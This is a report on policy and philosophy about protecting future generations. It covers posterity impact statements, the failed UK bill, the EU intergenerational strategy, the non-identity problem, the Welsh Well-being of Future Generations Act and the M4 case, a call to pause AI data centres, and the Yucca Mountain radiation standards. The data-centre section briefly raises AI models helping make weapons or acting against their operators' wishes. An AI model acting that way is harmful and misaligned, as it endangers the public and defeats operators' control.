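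The legislators behind the bill would have to research its long-term effects and publish their findings for the opposing party to attack. The assessment would have no end date and would not discount effects merely because they came later. Assessors could ignore a distant effect only if they had no reason to think it more likely under the proposed policy than under the alternative. At the solvent plant, this rule would correct the mistake made at scoping. Assessors would keep the leak in year 200 in the study, because burying waste makes a leak more likely than burning it does. They would leave out the plant's influence on an election in year 200, because nobody can say which candidate it would help.

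After a bad result, sponsors suffer only embarrassment under "soft" liability but face a formal sanction under "hard" liability. John and MacAskill's example of a sanction is an insurance premium that covers the expected damage. If a bill had a 10% chance of causing $500 million in damage, the premium would be about $50 million. A sponsor who halved the risk by requiring better liners would save $25 million, which is a reason to require them before the vote. Expected benefits could offset expected costs, so that legislators also gain from helping future people.

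The premium, like the solvent plant's repair fund, depends on somebody looking after the money. Offsetting lets a sponsor cancel almost any harm on paper by forecasting large enough benefits for the twenty-fourth century, and nobody will be able to check the forecast in time. Soft liability avoids both problems, but it relies on politicians being embarrassed by consequences that will occur long after they die.

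### The British bill

Lord Bird, a member of the House of Lords, tried to write a similar duty into British law. His Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill reached its third reading in the Lords on 4 February 2022, according to Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2022). Neither that bill nor the version he introduced in the next session became law.

The later text, published by the UK Parliament, would have required any public body proposing a change in policy, taxation or public spending to publish a "future generations impact assessment" or explain why it did not need one. Changes made for defence or national security were exempt, which would have excluded some of the technologies most capable of permanent harm. The duty would not have applied to companies, and a permit for one solvent plant is arguably not a change in policy.

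The bill would have required assessors to consider the likely impact on all future generations, "including at least 25 years" from publication. Its wording gave John and MacAskill the open-ended period they want, but an official with a deadline would probably treat the 25-year minimum as the requirement. An assessment that short would not cover the plant liner's full life of a hundred years.

The assessment would have measured a proposal against the wellbeing objectives that the public body sets for itself in pursuit of national goals. If it found an adverse impact, the body would have had to publish a plan to mitigate it, but could still have gone ahead with the proposal.

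The bill was stronger on enforcement than this suggests. It would have created a Future Generations Commission and required public bodies to take all reasonable steps to follow its recommendations unless they had good reason not to. The Commission or any person could have gone to the High Court within a year of the act complained of, and courts could have imposed fines. On the face of the text, a living person could have sued without first showing an imminent injury of their own, which American law does not now allow. The right to sue covered breaches of the general wellbeing duty and of the duty to respond to the Commission, but it did not directly cover the duty to publish an assessment. The general duty included having regard to any relevant assessment, so a body that had written a poor one, or none, might have had a defence.

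### Europe's strategy on intergenerational fairness

Alberto Alemanno, a professor of EU law, has campaigned for a comparable duty in the European Union. Alemanno (2024), in *Protecting Future People's Future*, reports that 81 of 196 national constitutions mention future generations, but only about 32 impose a duty. He argues that legal texts and scattered new institutions are not enough, and that every public authority must consider the long-term effects of its decisions. Alemanno and Dirth (2023), in *Future generations must be given a seat at the EU table*, called for a European Commissioner to act as a guardian. The Good Lobby, a campaign group Alemanno founded, proposed in its *Manifesto For Future Generations* (2024) that this commissioner be a first vice-president of the Commission. The group also demanded a declaration on the rights of future generations and a future generations impact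 assessment within the Better Regulation Guidelines, the rules by which the Commission prepares new laws.

The EU has since appointed a commissioner, though not at that rank, and the portfolio also covers youth, culture and sport. In November 2025, *Impact Assessment for Intergenerational Fairness*, from the Jesuit policy centre JESC in Brussels, outlined an assessment that would be simple enough to fit the Commission's promise to cut regulatory burdens.

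The European Commission's *Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* (2026), published on 5 March, does not commit to a posterity impact statement. It promises support for an AI-enabled tool for analysing the future effects of policies, an index of fairness between generations, and a progress report in early 2028. Its main assessment procedure is the existing youth check, which the Commission must apply to the main new initiatives in its annual work programme. Officials judge whether an initiative is relevant to young people, consult some of them and, in some cases, analyse the effects further in an impact assessment.

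Consulting young people is worthwhile, but they are not the future generations at issue here. A twenty-year-old can answer a questionnaire and will soon be able to vote ministers out, but she will die long before the solvent plant leaks. Several of the national schemes that the strategy praises, such as Germany's *Jugend-Check* and the Swedish assessment of effects on children, have the same limit.

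The Good Lobby (2026) welcomed the strategy but criticized it for mostly reusing old tools, creating no enforceable principle and not engaging with the coming revision of the Better Regulation rules, which the Commission presented on 28 April 2026. The EEB, a federation of environmental groups, writes in *The Commission wants Better Regulation, but for whom?* (2026) that the revision further defines when "urgency" can justify skipping impact assessments and public consultation. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2026) describes the reform as adapting EU lawmaking to demands for speed. If a test of fairness to future generations is part of the ordinary impact assessment, officials who skip the assessment also skip the test, and urgent decisions about new technology are among those most likely to need the test.

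### The non-identity problem

All these proposals assume that a policy can harm people who do not exist yet. The British philosopher Derek Parfit showed in the 1980s that this is surprisingly hard to justify. Suppose a government has to choose between licensing solvent plants like the one by the river all over the country and insisting on a cleaner but more expensive process. It licenses the plants, and two centuries later the waste reaches the groundwater. The argument that this wrongs nobody has five premises:

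1. Who a person is depends on the egg and sperm they came from. Had their parents conceived a month later, a different child would have been born.
2. Licensing the plants changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After two centuries, nobody alive would have existed under the cleaner process.
3. The people who drink the water fall ill more often, but their lives are still worth living.
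4. A policy harms a person only if it makes that person worse off than they would otherwise have been.
5. Effects on people count against a policy only if the policy harms someone.

These particular people would not have been born if the cleaner process had been used, so the plants have not made them worse off. It follows that the poisoned water is no reason against the plants. Almost nobody accepts this conclusion, so at least one premise must be rejected. The first three are hard to dispute, although the second becomes true only over time. Children already born when the government decides are ordinary victims if the waste reaches them, so the puzzle does not apply to harm in the next few decades.

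One reply drops the fifth premise and compares outcomes impersonally. On this view, a future in which a million people have clean water is better than one in which a different million have poisoned water. This fits how assessors already work, since they estimate cases of illness rather than the fate of named individuals. The comparison is harder when the policy also changes how many people there are. Suppose the cleaner process leads to a million people with a welfare of 10 each, and the cheap one, by making the country richer for a time, leads to 1.2 million people with a welfare of 9. The totals are 10 million and 10.8 million, so an assessor who adds up welfare has to recommend the poisoned water. Comparing averages avoids that result, but it would put a handful of very happy people above a large population that is nearly as happy. Thompson also raises the political worry that citizens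 care about making people worse off and may be moved much less by an appeal to impersonal value.

Another reply rejects the fourth premise. In 2003 the philosopher Rahul Kumar argued that one person can wrong another without making them worse off. On a view of this kind, whoever lives by the river will have a claim to drinkable water, and a government that knowingly poisons it violates that claim. Regulators can apply this easily, because they can limit solvent per litre without knowing who will drink the water. A critic may say that the victims would waive the claim if they understood that they owed their existence to the plants. Perhaps some would, but being glad to exist isn't giving permission, and the government cannot ask them. A more serious limitation is that a threshold doesn't rule out losses that leave people above it. As Caney notes, if each generation owes its successors only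 enough, it may favour itself once they have enough.

The remaining reply, which is close to Thompson's own, is to assess which options are left open rather than who is harmed. An assessor would ask whether whoever lives in year 200 will be able to dig up the waste, choose another water source or change the rules. This doesn't require identifying particular people, and it takes fewer forecasts. But closing an option matters only if somebody has a claim to it or the world is worse without it, so this reply depends on one of the other two for its moral force. It also needs a way to rank options, because every policy closes some and opens others. The wealth from cheap solvents, for example, creates options too.

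For contamination and disease, the threshold reply seems the best basis for an assessment, supplemented by the options test. Both work badly for extinction. If a technology killed everyone, there would be no later people to have claims or make choices, so only the impersonal reply explains what would be lost beyond the lives of those alive at the time. An assessor who wants to cover both kinds of case therefore needs more than one principle.

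### Speaking for people who cannot object

Constituents can vote out a member of parliament who misrepresents them, but future generations cannot correct or dismiss the people who claim to speak for them, and those people will be gone by the time future generations exist.

Some theorists propose electing legislators to represent the future. One proposal gives members of environmental groups a second vote for these legislators. Another gives everyone the second vote and lets the legislators delay laws. Thompson objects that environmental groups do not cover everything future people will care about, and that giving only some citizens a second vote is unequal. Under the universal scheme, he argues, the state would have to check which candidates truly represented the future. He thinks it more honest to admit that such representatives have no constituents. His model is the tribunes of the Roman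 Republic, who stood apart from ordinary politics and could intervene for the common people, although they had living constituents who elected them.

The role itself would hold Thompson's trustees to their task, since people given a defined job often come to take it seriously. A commission of experts would have knowledge but little legitimacy, because it would be unaccountable and unlike the people it represents. He sees more promise in randomly chosen citizens, like the members of British Columbia's assembly, who spent nine months studying electoral reform and became competent in a technical subject. The assembly's proposal went to a referendum, a check that future generations cannot provide.

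John and MacAskill also propose a permanent citizens' assembly for the future. In comments published in 2020, the physicist Jess Riedel asked what would make its members serve future people when nothing enforces the task and no feedback reaches them. John conceded that the design has no strong mechanism for increasing their concern, but replied that most people already care somewhat about the future and that members would be free of the elections, donors and party loyalties that stop politicians from acting on that concern. His reply is plausible for the next few decades, which the members or their children will see, but much less plausible for 200 years from now.

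*Who should represent future generations in climate planning* (2022) proposes selecting representatives by criteria that future generations could hypothetically accept. That gives critics a standard to appeal to, but living people still decide what future generations would accept. It seems safest to let such representatives demand reasons and delay decisions, but to leave the final say to people who can be removed from office. Thompson similarly says that the power to challenge matters more than the power to overrule.

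### Capture, box-ticking and repeal

Riedel asked whether posterity statements would improve the long-term future more than they would help people block projects for near-term reasons. He noted that environmental impact statements are already misused this way, even though their forecasts can often be checked within a reasonable time. With a posterity statement, a solvent maker could pay for an alarming study of a rival product's effects in year 200 and never be corrected.

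John called this the trickiest of Riedel's objections. He agreed that people have often used environmental assessments to obstruct projects on spurious grounds, and that posterity assessments would be harder to verify. He answered in part that a national legislature has more money for each assessment than a local authority, and fewer items to assess. An independent research body could also write the statements instead of politicians. To stop interest groups from capturing that body, professional associations or a lottery could choose the researchers, and its leaders could change often. He remained unsure which mechanism would work.

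Patel's *evaluation of longtermist institutional reform* suggests giving enforcement to one identifiable agency instead of the courts, so that somebody can fire its head if its judgements are unreasonable. This would make assessment more consistent and avoid much of the litigation that made American agencies pad their statements. But whoever could fire the head would usually belong to the government whose bills the agency had criticised, which would reduce the agency's independence.

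A weak duty to assess effects on future people encourages perfunctory compliance. Under the British bill, a department could have written a paragraph on why no assessment was needed, a response as perfunctory as NASA's list of its steel and aluminium. But governments may resist stronger measures. John and MacAskill prefer modest, advisory reforms for now, partly because Israel and Hungary soon abolished or weakened the more powerful institutions they had set up for future generations. They hope that modest bodies will build support for stronger ones, eventually including a legislative chamber for the future with the power to reject laws.

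Caney treats durability as a separate test of any such reform, and notes that it conflicts with ease of adoption. A constitutional amendment is hard to repeal for the same reason it is hard to pass. Having little power does not guarantee that an institution will survive either. Britain's Sustainable Development Commission could only advise, monitor and scrutinise government departments, and it closed in 2011 after eleven years. The US Congress abolished its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, although the office had no power over legislation and 91% of congressional staff in a 1990 survey had rated its reports useful or very useful.

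## Wales: a law and a commissioner for future generations

Lord Bird modelled his bill on the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015. No country had passed a similar law before, according to *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a review of the Act's first ten years by the Welsh Parliament's Equality and Social Justice Committee. The Act requires public bodies to meet present needs without compromising the needs of future generations. It also created a commissioner to advise and encourage those bodies.

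### Seven goals and five ways of working

The Act sets seven goals for Wales. The country should be prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal and globally responsible, and it should have cohesive communities and a vibrant culture with a thriving Welsh language. Each public body under the Act has to set objectives that contribute as much as possible to these goals, take steps to meet those objectives, and report on progress. In March 2026 the Act covered 56 bodies, eight of them added in 2024. The 56 include the Welsh ministers, local councils, health boards and the environmental regulator, Natural Resources Wales. Private companies have no duties under the Act.

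Public bodies must also take account of five "ways of working":

- long-term: balancing short-term needs against the need to safeguard long-term ones;
- prevention: acting to stop problems from arising or getting worse;
- integration: considering how an objective affects all seven goals, the body's other objectives and those of other bodies;
- collaboration: working with anyone who could help to meet the objectives;
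- involvement: including people with an interest in the goals, who should reflect the diversity of the area.

Suppose the solvent company applies to a Welsh council for permission to build its plant. Under prevention, the official handling the application should ask whether an incinerator or retrievable drums would avoid the leak. Integration means considering the water supply as well as the jobs, and collaboration means asking the regulator and the health board what they know about old waste pits. Involvement is harder because the official can't consult people who haven't been born yet. The long-term heading doesn't specify how many years to consider, so a hurried official could stop at the plant's closure and leave out the leak in year 200.

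The Act requires nothing like the American environmental impact statement. The Welsh Local Government Association complained to the Senedd committee that the Act provides no obvious way to test whether a decision advances the goals, and sets no consequences if it doesn't. If the council considers all five headings and still thinks the jobs matter more, it can approve the pit.

The commissioner could not forbid it either. The commissioner's strongest power, under section 20 of the Act, is to review how a public body works. The body must take part, supply evidence and respond to the recommendations, but it does not have to follow them. The deputy commissioner, Marie Brousseau-Navarro, sorts Welsh commissioners into three types. Regulators, such as the Welsh Language Commissioner, can enforce legal standards. Champions, such as the Children's Commissioner, defend a particular group, usually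 with the backing of a declaration of rights. The Future Generations Commissioner is a promoter, the weakest type, whose role is to encourage and advise. The Act gives future generations no enforceable rights for a champion to defend, although people who cannot speak for themselves might seem to need a champion.

### The M4 relief road

The M4 motorway is often congested around the city of Newport. The Welsh Government proposed building 23 kilometres of new six-lane motorway to the south. *Being Reasonable* (Smyth, 2020), a doctoral thesis on the public inquiry into the proposal, puts the cost at over £1.5 billion. The route crossed the Gwent Levels, low-lying land drained by old ditches called reens. The law protects parts of the Levels for their wildlife.

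The government that had brought in the Act was now promoting the road and saw no conflict between the two. James Byrne's *Written Statement*, an objection to the scheme, quotes the government's sustainable development report as concluding that the road's impacts "are balanced with opportunities which align with the well-being goals".

Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, disagreed. In *Summary Proof of Evidence* (Howe, 2017), she told the inquiry that the road was not in the best interests of future generations and did not adequately support the goals. She also argued that ministers had not properly followed the five ways of working, and that Wales could do more for future generations by spending the £1 billion on something else. In BBC News' *M4 plan could set dangerous precedent, says commissioner*, she accused ministers of misinterpreting their own law.

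The two sides differed over whether a gain under one goal can make up for a loss under another. The government's report treated the goals as something to balance against each other. Howe's full *Proof of evidence* said that a proposal should contribute as much as possible to all seven. Almost any project creates jobs, so almost any project would pass if gains could freely offset losses. But very few would pass if no goal could suffer at all, since even a new railway takes land from wildlife. The Act does not set a standard between these extremes, so an assessor can follow it faithfully and still conclude either that a project passes or that it fails.

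The inquiry sat for 83 days between February 2017 and March 2018. According to Smyth, promoters and objectors closely contested whether the road complied with the Act, and some called the inquiry a test case for the Act. BBC News' *M4 relief road* reports that the inspector, Bill Wadrup, found a "compelling case" for the road and rejected the 28 alternatives, which included a ten-mile tunnel costing £10 billion. He recommended building the road, so he evidently did not think the Act prevented it.

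### What the decision letter says

On 4 June 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, refused to authorise the road. Drakeford (2019) gave two reasons in *Various Schemes and Orders in Relation to the M4 Corridor Around Newport* and said that each was enough by itself.

The first reason was that the Cabinet had decided five weeks earlier not to fund the road, given its cost, other demands on the capital budget and uncertainty about future finances. The inspector had relied on the government's assurance that funds were available, and Drakeford did not dispute the inspector's finding that the road would be good value. But without funding the road would not be built and would bring no benefits, so there was no case for forcing people to sell their land. Drakeford considered authorising the scheme anyway in case money became available later, but decided against it because the owners would have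 faced years of uncertainty.

The second reason was the environment. Drakeford wrote that he would have refused the road even if it had been likely to go ahead, because he gave more weight than the inspector to environmental harm. He stressed the substantial damage to the protected sites on the Levels, their ditches and their wildlife, and a "permanent adverse impact" on the historic landscape. He called only the landscape impact permanent, and did not say how long the damage to wildlife would last or whether anyone could repair it. He did not challenge the inspector's account of what the road would do. They disagreed about how much the losses mattered, so a better forecast would not have settled the disagreement.

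Drakeford names the Act once, near the end of the letter, among paragraphs on other legal duties such as those on walking and cycling and on habitats. He concludes that refusing the road would not breach the Act, and that the Act did not oblige him to authorise a road that nobody would build. So he considered the Act as a possible objection to refusal, not as a reason for it. He never mentions the commissioner. The only other reference to the Act is indirect: he includes the government's well-being objectives in a list of everything he took into account.

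The commissioner's office has since linked the Act more closely to the road's refusal. The commissioner's *Response to M4 report findings* calls the road incompatible with the Act, and the ten-year report, *Adroddiad Cenedlaethau'r Dyfodol 2025*, lists "ambitious transport policies" among the changes the Act has helped to bring about. Neither says that the Act decided the matter, and anyone who makes that claim has to explain why the minister who refused the road gave other reasons.

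One explanation is that lawyers help to draft such letters to survive a challenge in court, so the letters may leave out political influences. Howe's evidence gave the inquiry an official critic, when the government might otherwise have found it easier to dominate, and may have made refusal more respectable. This is plausible but hard to show, and Howe herself was among the witnesses who told the Senedd committee how difficult it is to establish that any decision was made because of the Act.

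Drakeford could have refused the road without the Act, because his power to do so came from highways law. A different First Minister who had the money and wanted the road could have approved it, cited the government's own report that the scheme fitted the goals, and written an equally short paragraph finding no breach. The Act probably contributed to the political climate in which Drakeford decided, but it would not have protected the Levels from a First Minister who weighed the losses as the inspector did.

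Whatever its cause, the refusal left later governments free to propose the road again, whereas building the motorway would have permanently damaged the historic landscape.

### Ten years of slow progress

The Senedd committee took evidence between May and December 2025 and published its findings in March 2026. It found good practice in places but little change across the system. Derek Walker, who succeeded Howe as commissioner, told the committee that Wales was not on track to achieve the seven goals, although public bodies were getting better at applying the Act. He had already told BBC News that he was "frustrated at progress" (*Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*). The Auditor General, who examines how public bodies carry out their duties, found that some had given the Act little or no explicit consideration.

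The committee considered prevention the most pressing problem. Preventing a harm costs money this year and saves money later, often in somebody else's budget, and public bodies in Wales have annual budgets and heavy immediate demands. Walker wanted the government to ring-fence money for prevention. The Auditor General suggested a looser approach, in which ministers would encourage such spending in other ways. The government rejected both proposals, arguing that prevention should influence every decision and is therefore hard to separate out. The committee did not accept this argument, which is weak because the government cannot tell whether its spending on prevention is rising unless it knows how much it spends.

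Progress is also hard to measure. Some bodies set objectives for more than a decade and others for five years or less, sometimes to match political cycles. Five years is a short period for a law about future generations. Walker said it was impossible to assess progress towards objectives without a common framework for setting and measuring them.

The Act generates a lot of paperwork. The Vale of Glamorgan Council said that preparing the local well-being assessment and plan takes up nearly half of each five-year cycle. The Welsh Local Government Association said that bodies meet the reporting requirements but that people often ignore the reports. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, warned of "future-generations washing", in which officials adopt the Act's vocabulary and carry on as before. Wales has produced many unread assessments with hardly any threat from the courts, so the fear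 of lawsuits that critics blame for the length of American environmental reviews cannot fully explain such paperwork.

The Act's defenders argue that ten years is a short time to change how a whole public sector thinks, especially when those years included Brexit and the Covid-19 pandemic. Calvin Jones, an economist, told the committee that the commissioner's office has only about £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion. Several witnesses said that the Act had changed public discussion in Wales and inspired campaigners abroad. These effects are real, but a change in discussion would help the people who drink the water in year 200 only if it also changed what went into the pit.

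### Encouragement or enforcement

By the time of the committee's report, nobody had successfully used the Act to challenge a public body's decision. Food Sense Wales, which works on food policy, pointed to failed attempts to use it against planning decisions on fast food outlets. Caer Smyth, who wrote the thesis on the M4 inquiry, told the committee that some parts of the Act look suitable for judicial review, including the duty to take account of the five ways of working. She said these duties are procedural, like those in environmental impact assessment. A successful case would therefore require public bodies to examine the likely effects of a decision properly before making it, which is roughly what American courts once enforced.

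Jane Hutt, the Cabinet Secretary responsible for the Act, said that its lack of legally enforceable rights had been an "intentional policy choice". Public Health Wales, the Welsh NHS Confederation and others feared that stricter enforcement would replace collaboration with a culture of compliance. Jane Davidson, the former minister who helped originate the Act, also preferred encouragement to enforcement. Wales Environment Link, a network of environmental groups, argued that advice had been right for the first few years, while public bodies were learning their duties, but that progress now required stronger measures.

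The section 20 power does not fill the gap. By March 2026 only Howe had used it, and only twice. She said that the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to produce action, but the Institute of Welsh Affairs thought it unclear whether the completed reviews had changed anything. Reviews are also expensive. The commissioner's office used to save up for them, but new accounting rules stop it from holding reserves, so it depends on money from the Welsh Government, whose ministers it may want to review. The committee called this unacceptable and recommended that the Senedd eventually appoint and fund the commissioner.

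The committee found the evidence on enforcement fairly evenly split. It recommended that the next government strengthen accountability and consider letting the commissioner go to court over decisions that conflict with the Act's principles and goals. Howe preferred a narrower power to ask a court to act when a body fails to comply with the requirements of a section 20 review. As the law stands, that power could make a body respond to the commissioner's recommendations but could not make it change course. The wider power would matter more, but a judge would then have to decide how much loss under one goal a gain under another can excuse, which is the question that divided the M4 inquiry.

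Israel provides the strongest warning against a powerful commissioner. Two academics, Suzanna Nesom and Eleanor Mackillop, told the committee that Israel's commissioner for future generations had considerable powers, including the power to delay legislation, and that this ultimately led to the post ending after a single term. Legislators are likely to be annoyed by an office that can delay laws, and they can abolish it. The Welsh post has lasted longer with much weaker powers and has survived a change of governing party.

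Israel is only one case, though. A commissioner who could delay only decisions that threatened irreversible harm would have fewer chances to make enemies than one who could delay any bill. Nobody in Wales has tried this. People would also disagree about which harms count as irreversible, but that is worth debating before a decision is made.

### A pause on AI data centres

In November 2026 Walker called on the Welsh Government to stop approving new AI data centres until it had national guidance and safeguards in place, and to ensure that decisions were in line with the Act. He had no power to impose the pause himself. Stephen Price (2026), in *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*, reports that 66% of people in the commissioner's polling were concerned. Like the EU's youth check, the poll reached only living people, but politicians are more likely to respond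 to them than to future generations.

Walker called for the moratorium because of the data centres' effects on natural resources, climate commitments and local communities. Shipton reports in *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales* that CPRW, a countryside charity, backed him and stressed the combined impact of the developments.

Wales had 154 megawatts of data centre capacity in 2024, according to Senedd Research's *Data centres in Wales* (2026). Mansfield's *What does the data centre boom mean for Wales?*, also from Senedd Research, reports that five planned sites would add more than 1,400 megawatts. The zone in South Wales that the UK Government has set aside for AI development could need over 1,000 megawatts by the early 2030s, or about 13% of Wales's generating capacity in 2024. The UK Government expects the zone to attract around £10 billion of investment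 and support at least 5,000 jobs, but these include construction jobs, and a finished data centre employs few people.

A pause would give the government time to assess whether the grid and the rivers can support all these sites together. It would also delay investment, some of which might go elsewhere. It is less clear how much permanent harm the pause would avert. Nobody can realistically recover the carbon dioxide from gas burned to power a data centre, even if the building is later demolished.

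Ministers had already stepped in at one site. The developer Curtis Hall wants to build a data centre on a park-and-ride site in Cardiff and may run it on gas until it can get a grid connection. *Data centre plans put on hold as ministers intervene* (Molloy, 2026) reports that in August the government barred the council from granting permission while ministers considered the case. On 11 November, less than a day before the council's planning committee was due to meet, ministers "called in" the application, meaning that they will decide it themselves. *Huge data centre planned for Cardiff 'called in' by Welsh Government* (Shipton, 2026) lists their reasons: possible conflict with national policy on transport, energy and flood risk, the scale of the environmental impact, and public controversy beyond the area. They acted before Walker called for the pause, so the call-in is not evidence of his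 influence.

On 2 December, less than two weeks after reports of Walker's call, the economy minister Adam Price announced talks with a private investor about an energy park and data centre at Nant Helen, a former opencast mine. The Welsh Government owns the site through a company and had planned a rail testing centre there, but the project failed to attract private money. Shipton reports in *Welsh Government suspends investment in rail testing centre* that the minister expected the plans to address the usual concerns about data centres. Opponents say power demand could reach 350 megawatts.

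The announcement shows ministers pursuing a large new data centre site while the commissioner was asking them to approve none. It was not a sudden reply to the commissioner, because Mansfield had described the proposal in October in *Decision looms over rail testing centre as £330m investment remains unsecured*. As with the M4, the government is both promoting a project and responsible for the policy others will use to judge it.

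Walker's other, slower route is a section 20 review of energy policy, which he announced in July 2026. It is called Project Ynni, after the Welsh word for energy. According to Business News Wales' *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet* (2026), it examines how ministers and public bodies can move urgently to renewable energy in ways that benefit communities more. Stephen Price reports that the review was launched in the same week as the call for a pause. Walker could use it to ask how much of the new renewable electricity data centres would use. Ministers would have to respond to its recommendations, but they could still approve data centres in the meantime.

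The call for a pause covers energy, water, land and the people who live nearby, but not what the AI in the buildings might do, such as helping someone make a weapon or acting against its operators' wishes. The goal of a globally responsible Wales is broad enough to include such effects, but a Welsh planning inspector is badly placed to assess them, because the same building could run hospital records one year and a powerful new AI model the next, and the operator could change the software without applying for planning permission. Refusing the building might also move the computing to another country. That would protect the Welsh river, but a dangerous model could still harm people in Wales from abroad.

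## Nuclear waste: setting safety limits for a million years

A Welsh council can apply Wales's law on future generations without looking beyond a project's closure, but nuclear regulators have to look much further ahead because spent reactor fuel stays dangerous for longer than any government has lasted. The United States has written unusually precise rules for Yucca Mountain, a ridge in the Nevada desert where it planned to bury up to 70,000 tonnes of spent fuel and other highly radioactive waste. The rules limit the radiation dose that a hypothetical person may receive from the repository in any year over the next million years.

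### A hypothetical person with a well

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote these rules, and the current text is in eCFR's *Public Health and Environmental Standards for Disposal*, part of the government's online code of regulations. The imaginary person, officially the "reasonably maximally exposed individual", lives above the most contaminated part of the groundwater flowing from the repository. She drinks two litres of it a day, and otherwise eats and lives like an average present-day resident of Amargosa Valley, a small desert town to the south. The Department of Energy, which would run the repository, must show the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that it can reasonably expect her yearly dose to stay within two limits:

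- 15 millirem for the first 10,000 years after the repository closes;
- 100 millirem from then until one million years.

A millirem measures how much radiation a person receives and how it affects the body. Americans receive roughly 300 a year from natural sources.

The Yucca Mountain rules assume that someone will use the groundwater, which avoids a mistake in the solvent plant's assessment, where the aquifer was recorded as having no users. The rules also avoid the non-identity problem, because the limit protects whoever lives by the well. But a limit on one person's dose doesn't account for how many people are exposed. If a city drank the same water, the total harm would be much greater under the same limit.

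### From 10,000 years to a million

EPA's first version of the standards, in 2001, set limits for only 10,000 years. Congress had required the standards to be "based upon and consistent with" the advice of the National Academy of Sciences, and in 1995 the Academy had found no scientific basis for stopping at 10,000 years. Its experts thought that the site's geology was predictable for about a million years and that some important exposures might not occur for several hundred thousand years. They recommended assessing whether the repository would meet the standards at the time of greatest risk, as long as the geology would still be stable then.

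EPA replied that 10,000 years was the period it used for other long-lived hazardous waste, that many other countries used it too, and that later doses were too uncertain to regulate. It required the Department of Energy to calculate the peak dose after 10,000 years and publish it in the environmental impact statement, but set no limit on that dose.

Nevada and several environmental groups sued. In *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit rejected most of their arguments but struck down the 10,000-year period. (The institute, an industry group, had challenged a different part of the rules and lost.) Publishing the peak dose would have been enough under NEPA alone, but the judges held that it did not satisfy a law that called for a standard consistent with the Academy's advice.

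Public Citizen, one of the groups that sued, argued that 10,000 years would not protect the health of future generations. The court did not decide whether the period was fair to future generations. It enforced one unusual clause in the law and told EPA that it could ask Congress to change that law. The challenge also succeeded partly because of Nevada, which had its own present-day reasons for not wanting the waste.

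In 2005, EPA proposed a limit of 350 millirem for the period after 10,000 years. The figure was the estimated difference between natural radiation in Amargosa Valley and in Colorado, so the person at the well would receive no more in total than some Americans already do. Most commenters on the figure opposed it. The final rule, EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008), reduced the limit to 100 millirem, which many countries use as their limit for the public.

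That is still nearly seven times the earlier limit. EPA defended the difference with a simplified model of the site, in which the gap between low and high dose estimates grew about a hundredfold between year 10,000 and the time of the peak dose. EPA argued that with that much uncertainty, a model cannot reliably distinguish small differences in dose, and a strict limit would require precision that nobody has. Robert Fri, who had chaired the Academy's committee, told a Senate committee that applying the limit over such a long period and to such a highly exposed person risked excessive caution.

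But uncertainty can also justify a stricter limit, as it does when toxicologists divide a safe dose for animals by 100. Here it leads to a looser one, and the rule allows somebody alive in year 10,001 to receive far more radiation than somebody alive in year 9,999. The result resembles discounting distant harm, although EPA applied no discount rate. EPA accepts an obligation to future generations but sees no consensus on what it is or how long it lasts. Its best argument is that 100 millirem counts as safe for the public today, but international bodies recommend that as an overall limit for exposure from all non-medical sources, and the rule lets a single repository use all of it.

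### From a list of hazards to one number

To show that a repository will meet the limits, its builders estimate future doses with a set of linked computer models, called a performance assessment. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The Safety of a Repository at Yucca Mountain* (2008) summarises one such assessment.

Analysts begin by listing every feature, event and process that could affect the repository, such as a fault in the rock, an earthquake or corrosion. They then remove anything with less than one chance in 100 million of happening in a given year. Over a million years, a yearly chance just below that threshold adds up to almost 1%. They may also remove more likely items that would make no significant difference in the first 10,000 years, but for the later period the rules require them to consider corrosion, earthquakes, volcanism and climate change.

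The models then trace the path of water through the mountain. Some rain soaks into the rock, and a little of it may drip into the tunnels. Titanium shields keep the drips off the waste packages, which have an outer shell of corrosion-resistant nickel alloy and an inner one of stainless steel. Water that gets past the shields and both shells can dissolve some of the waste and carry it down to the water table, about 300 metres below, and then south towards the well. *Yucca Mountain 2008 Performance Assessment*, by Hansen, Brooks and colleagues, also describes how the barriers fail in these models. Magma flowing into the tunnels destroys every package, while an eruption throws the contents of a few into the air. Some packages and shields fail early because of undetected defects.

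The analysts treated chance events, such as the timing of an earthquake, separately from quantities that scientists know only roughly, such as the alloy's corrosion rate. They drew 300 sets of values for the 392 quantities of the second kind. For each set, they calculated the expected dose over time, weighting the effects of possible earthquakes, eruptions and early failures by their likelihood. They then took the mean and median of the 300 estimates at each point in time. A near-final version of the model gave similar results for three independent groups of 300 sets, so the sample seems to have been large enough.

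An expected dose is easy to mistake for a dose that someone will receive. Suppose that in some future year there is one chance in 10,000 that an eruption gives the person at the well 5,000 millirem. This adds 0.5 millirem to her expected dose, but she will almost certainly receive nothing from an eruption, and otherwise she will receive 50 times the later limit.

### The 2008 results and their critics

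The Department of Energy applied for a construction licence in June 2008. The highest projected mean dose in the first 10,000 years was 0.24 millirem, less than 2% of the limit. Over a million years, the projected median dose peaked at 0.96 millirem, about as much as a passenger receives on a two-hour flight. The estimate at the 95th percentile was 9.1 millirem, and the highest estimate was about 40 millirem.

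The highest dose in the first period came at its end, in year 10,000. The median dose did not peak until about year 800,000. The old rule's limits would therefore have ended long before the greatest risk, as the Academy had warned.

The department filed its application four months before EPA finished the new rule, so it compared the median with the proposed limit of 350 millirem. The final rule requires the mean, because the median does not reflect how bad the worst results are. If 290 runs gave a dose of 1 millirem and the other 10 gave 4,000, the median would be 1 and the mean about 134, which is above the final limit of 100. The change would not have affected the outcome in this case, because the highest result was 40 millirem and the mean could not have been higher than that.

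Criticisms of what went into the models are stronger. Hansen and colleagues found that most of the expected dose came from earthquakes and magma, but they acknowledge that the assessment did not represent the uncertainty about how often earthquakes of different sizes occur. The spread of results therefore understates the uncertainty about one of the main hazards.

Nevada filed more than 200 objections. One concerned the drip shields, which the department planned to install only when it was ready to close the repository, about a century after the first waste went in. The forecast so assumed that people not yet born would pay for thousands of titanium shields and install them. Nevada also objected to the corrosion estimates, which extrapolate from tests lasting a few years to periods of hundreds of thousands of years.

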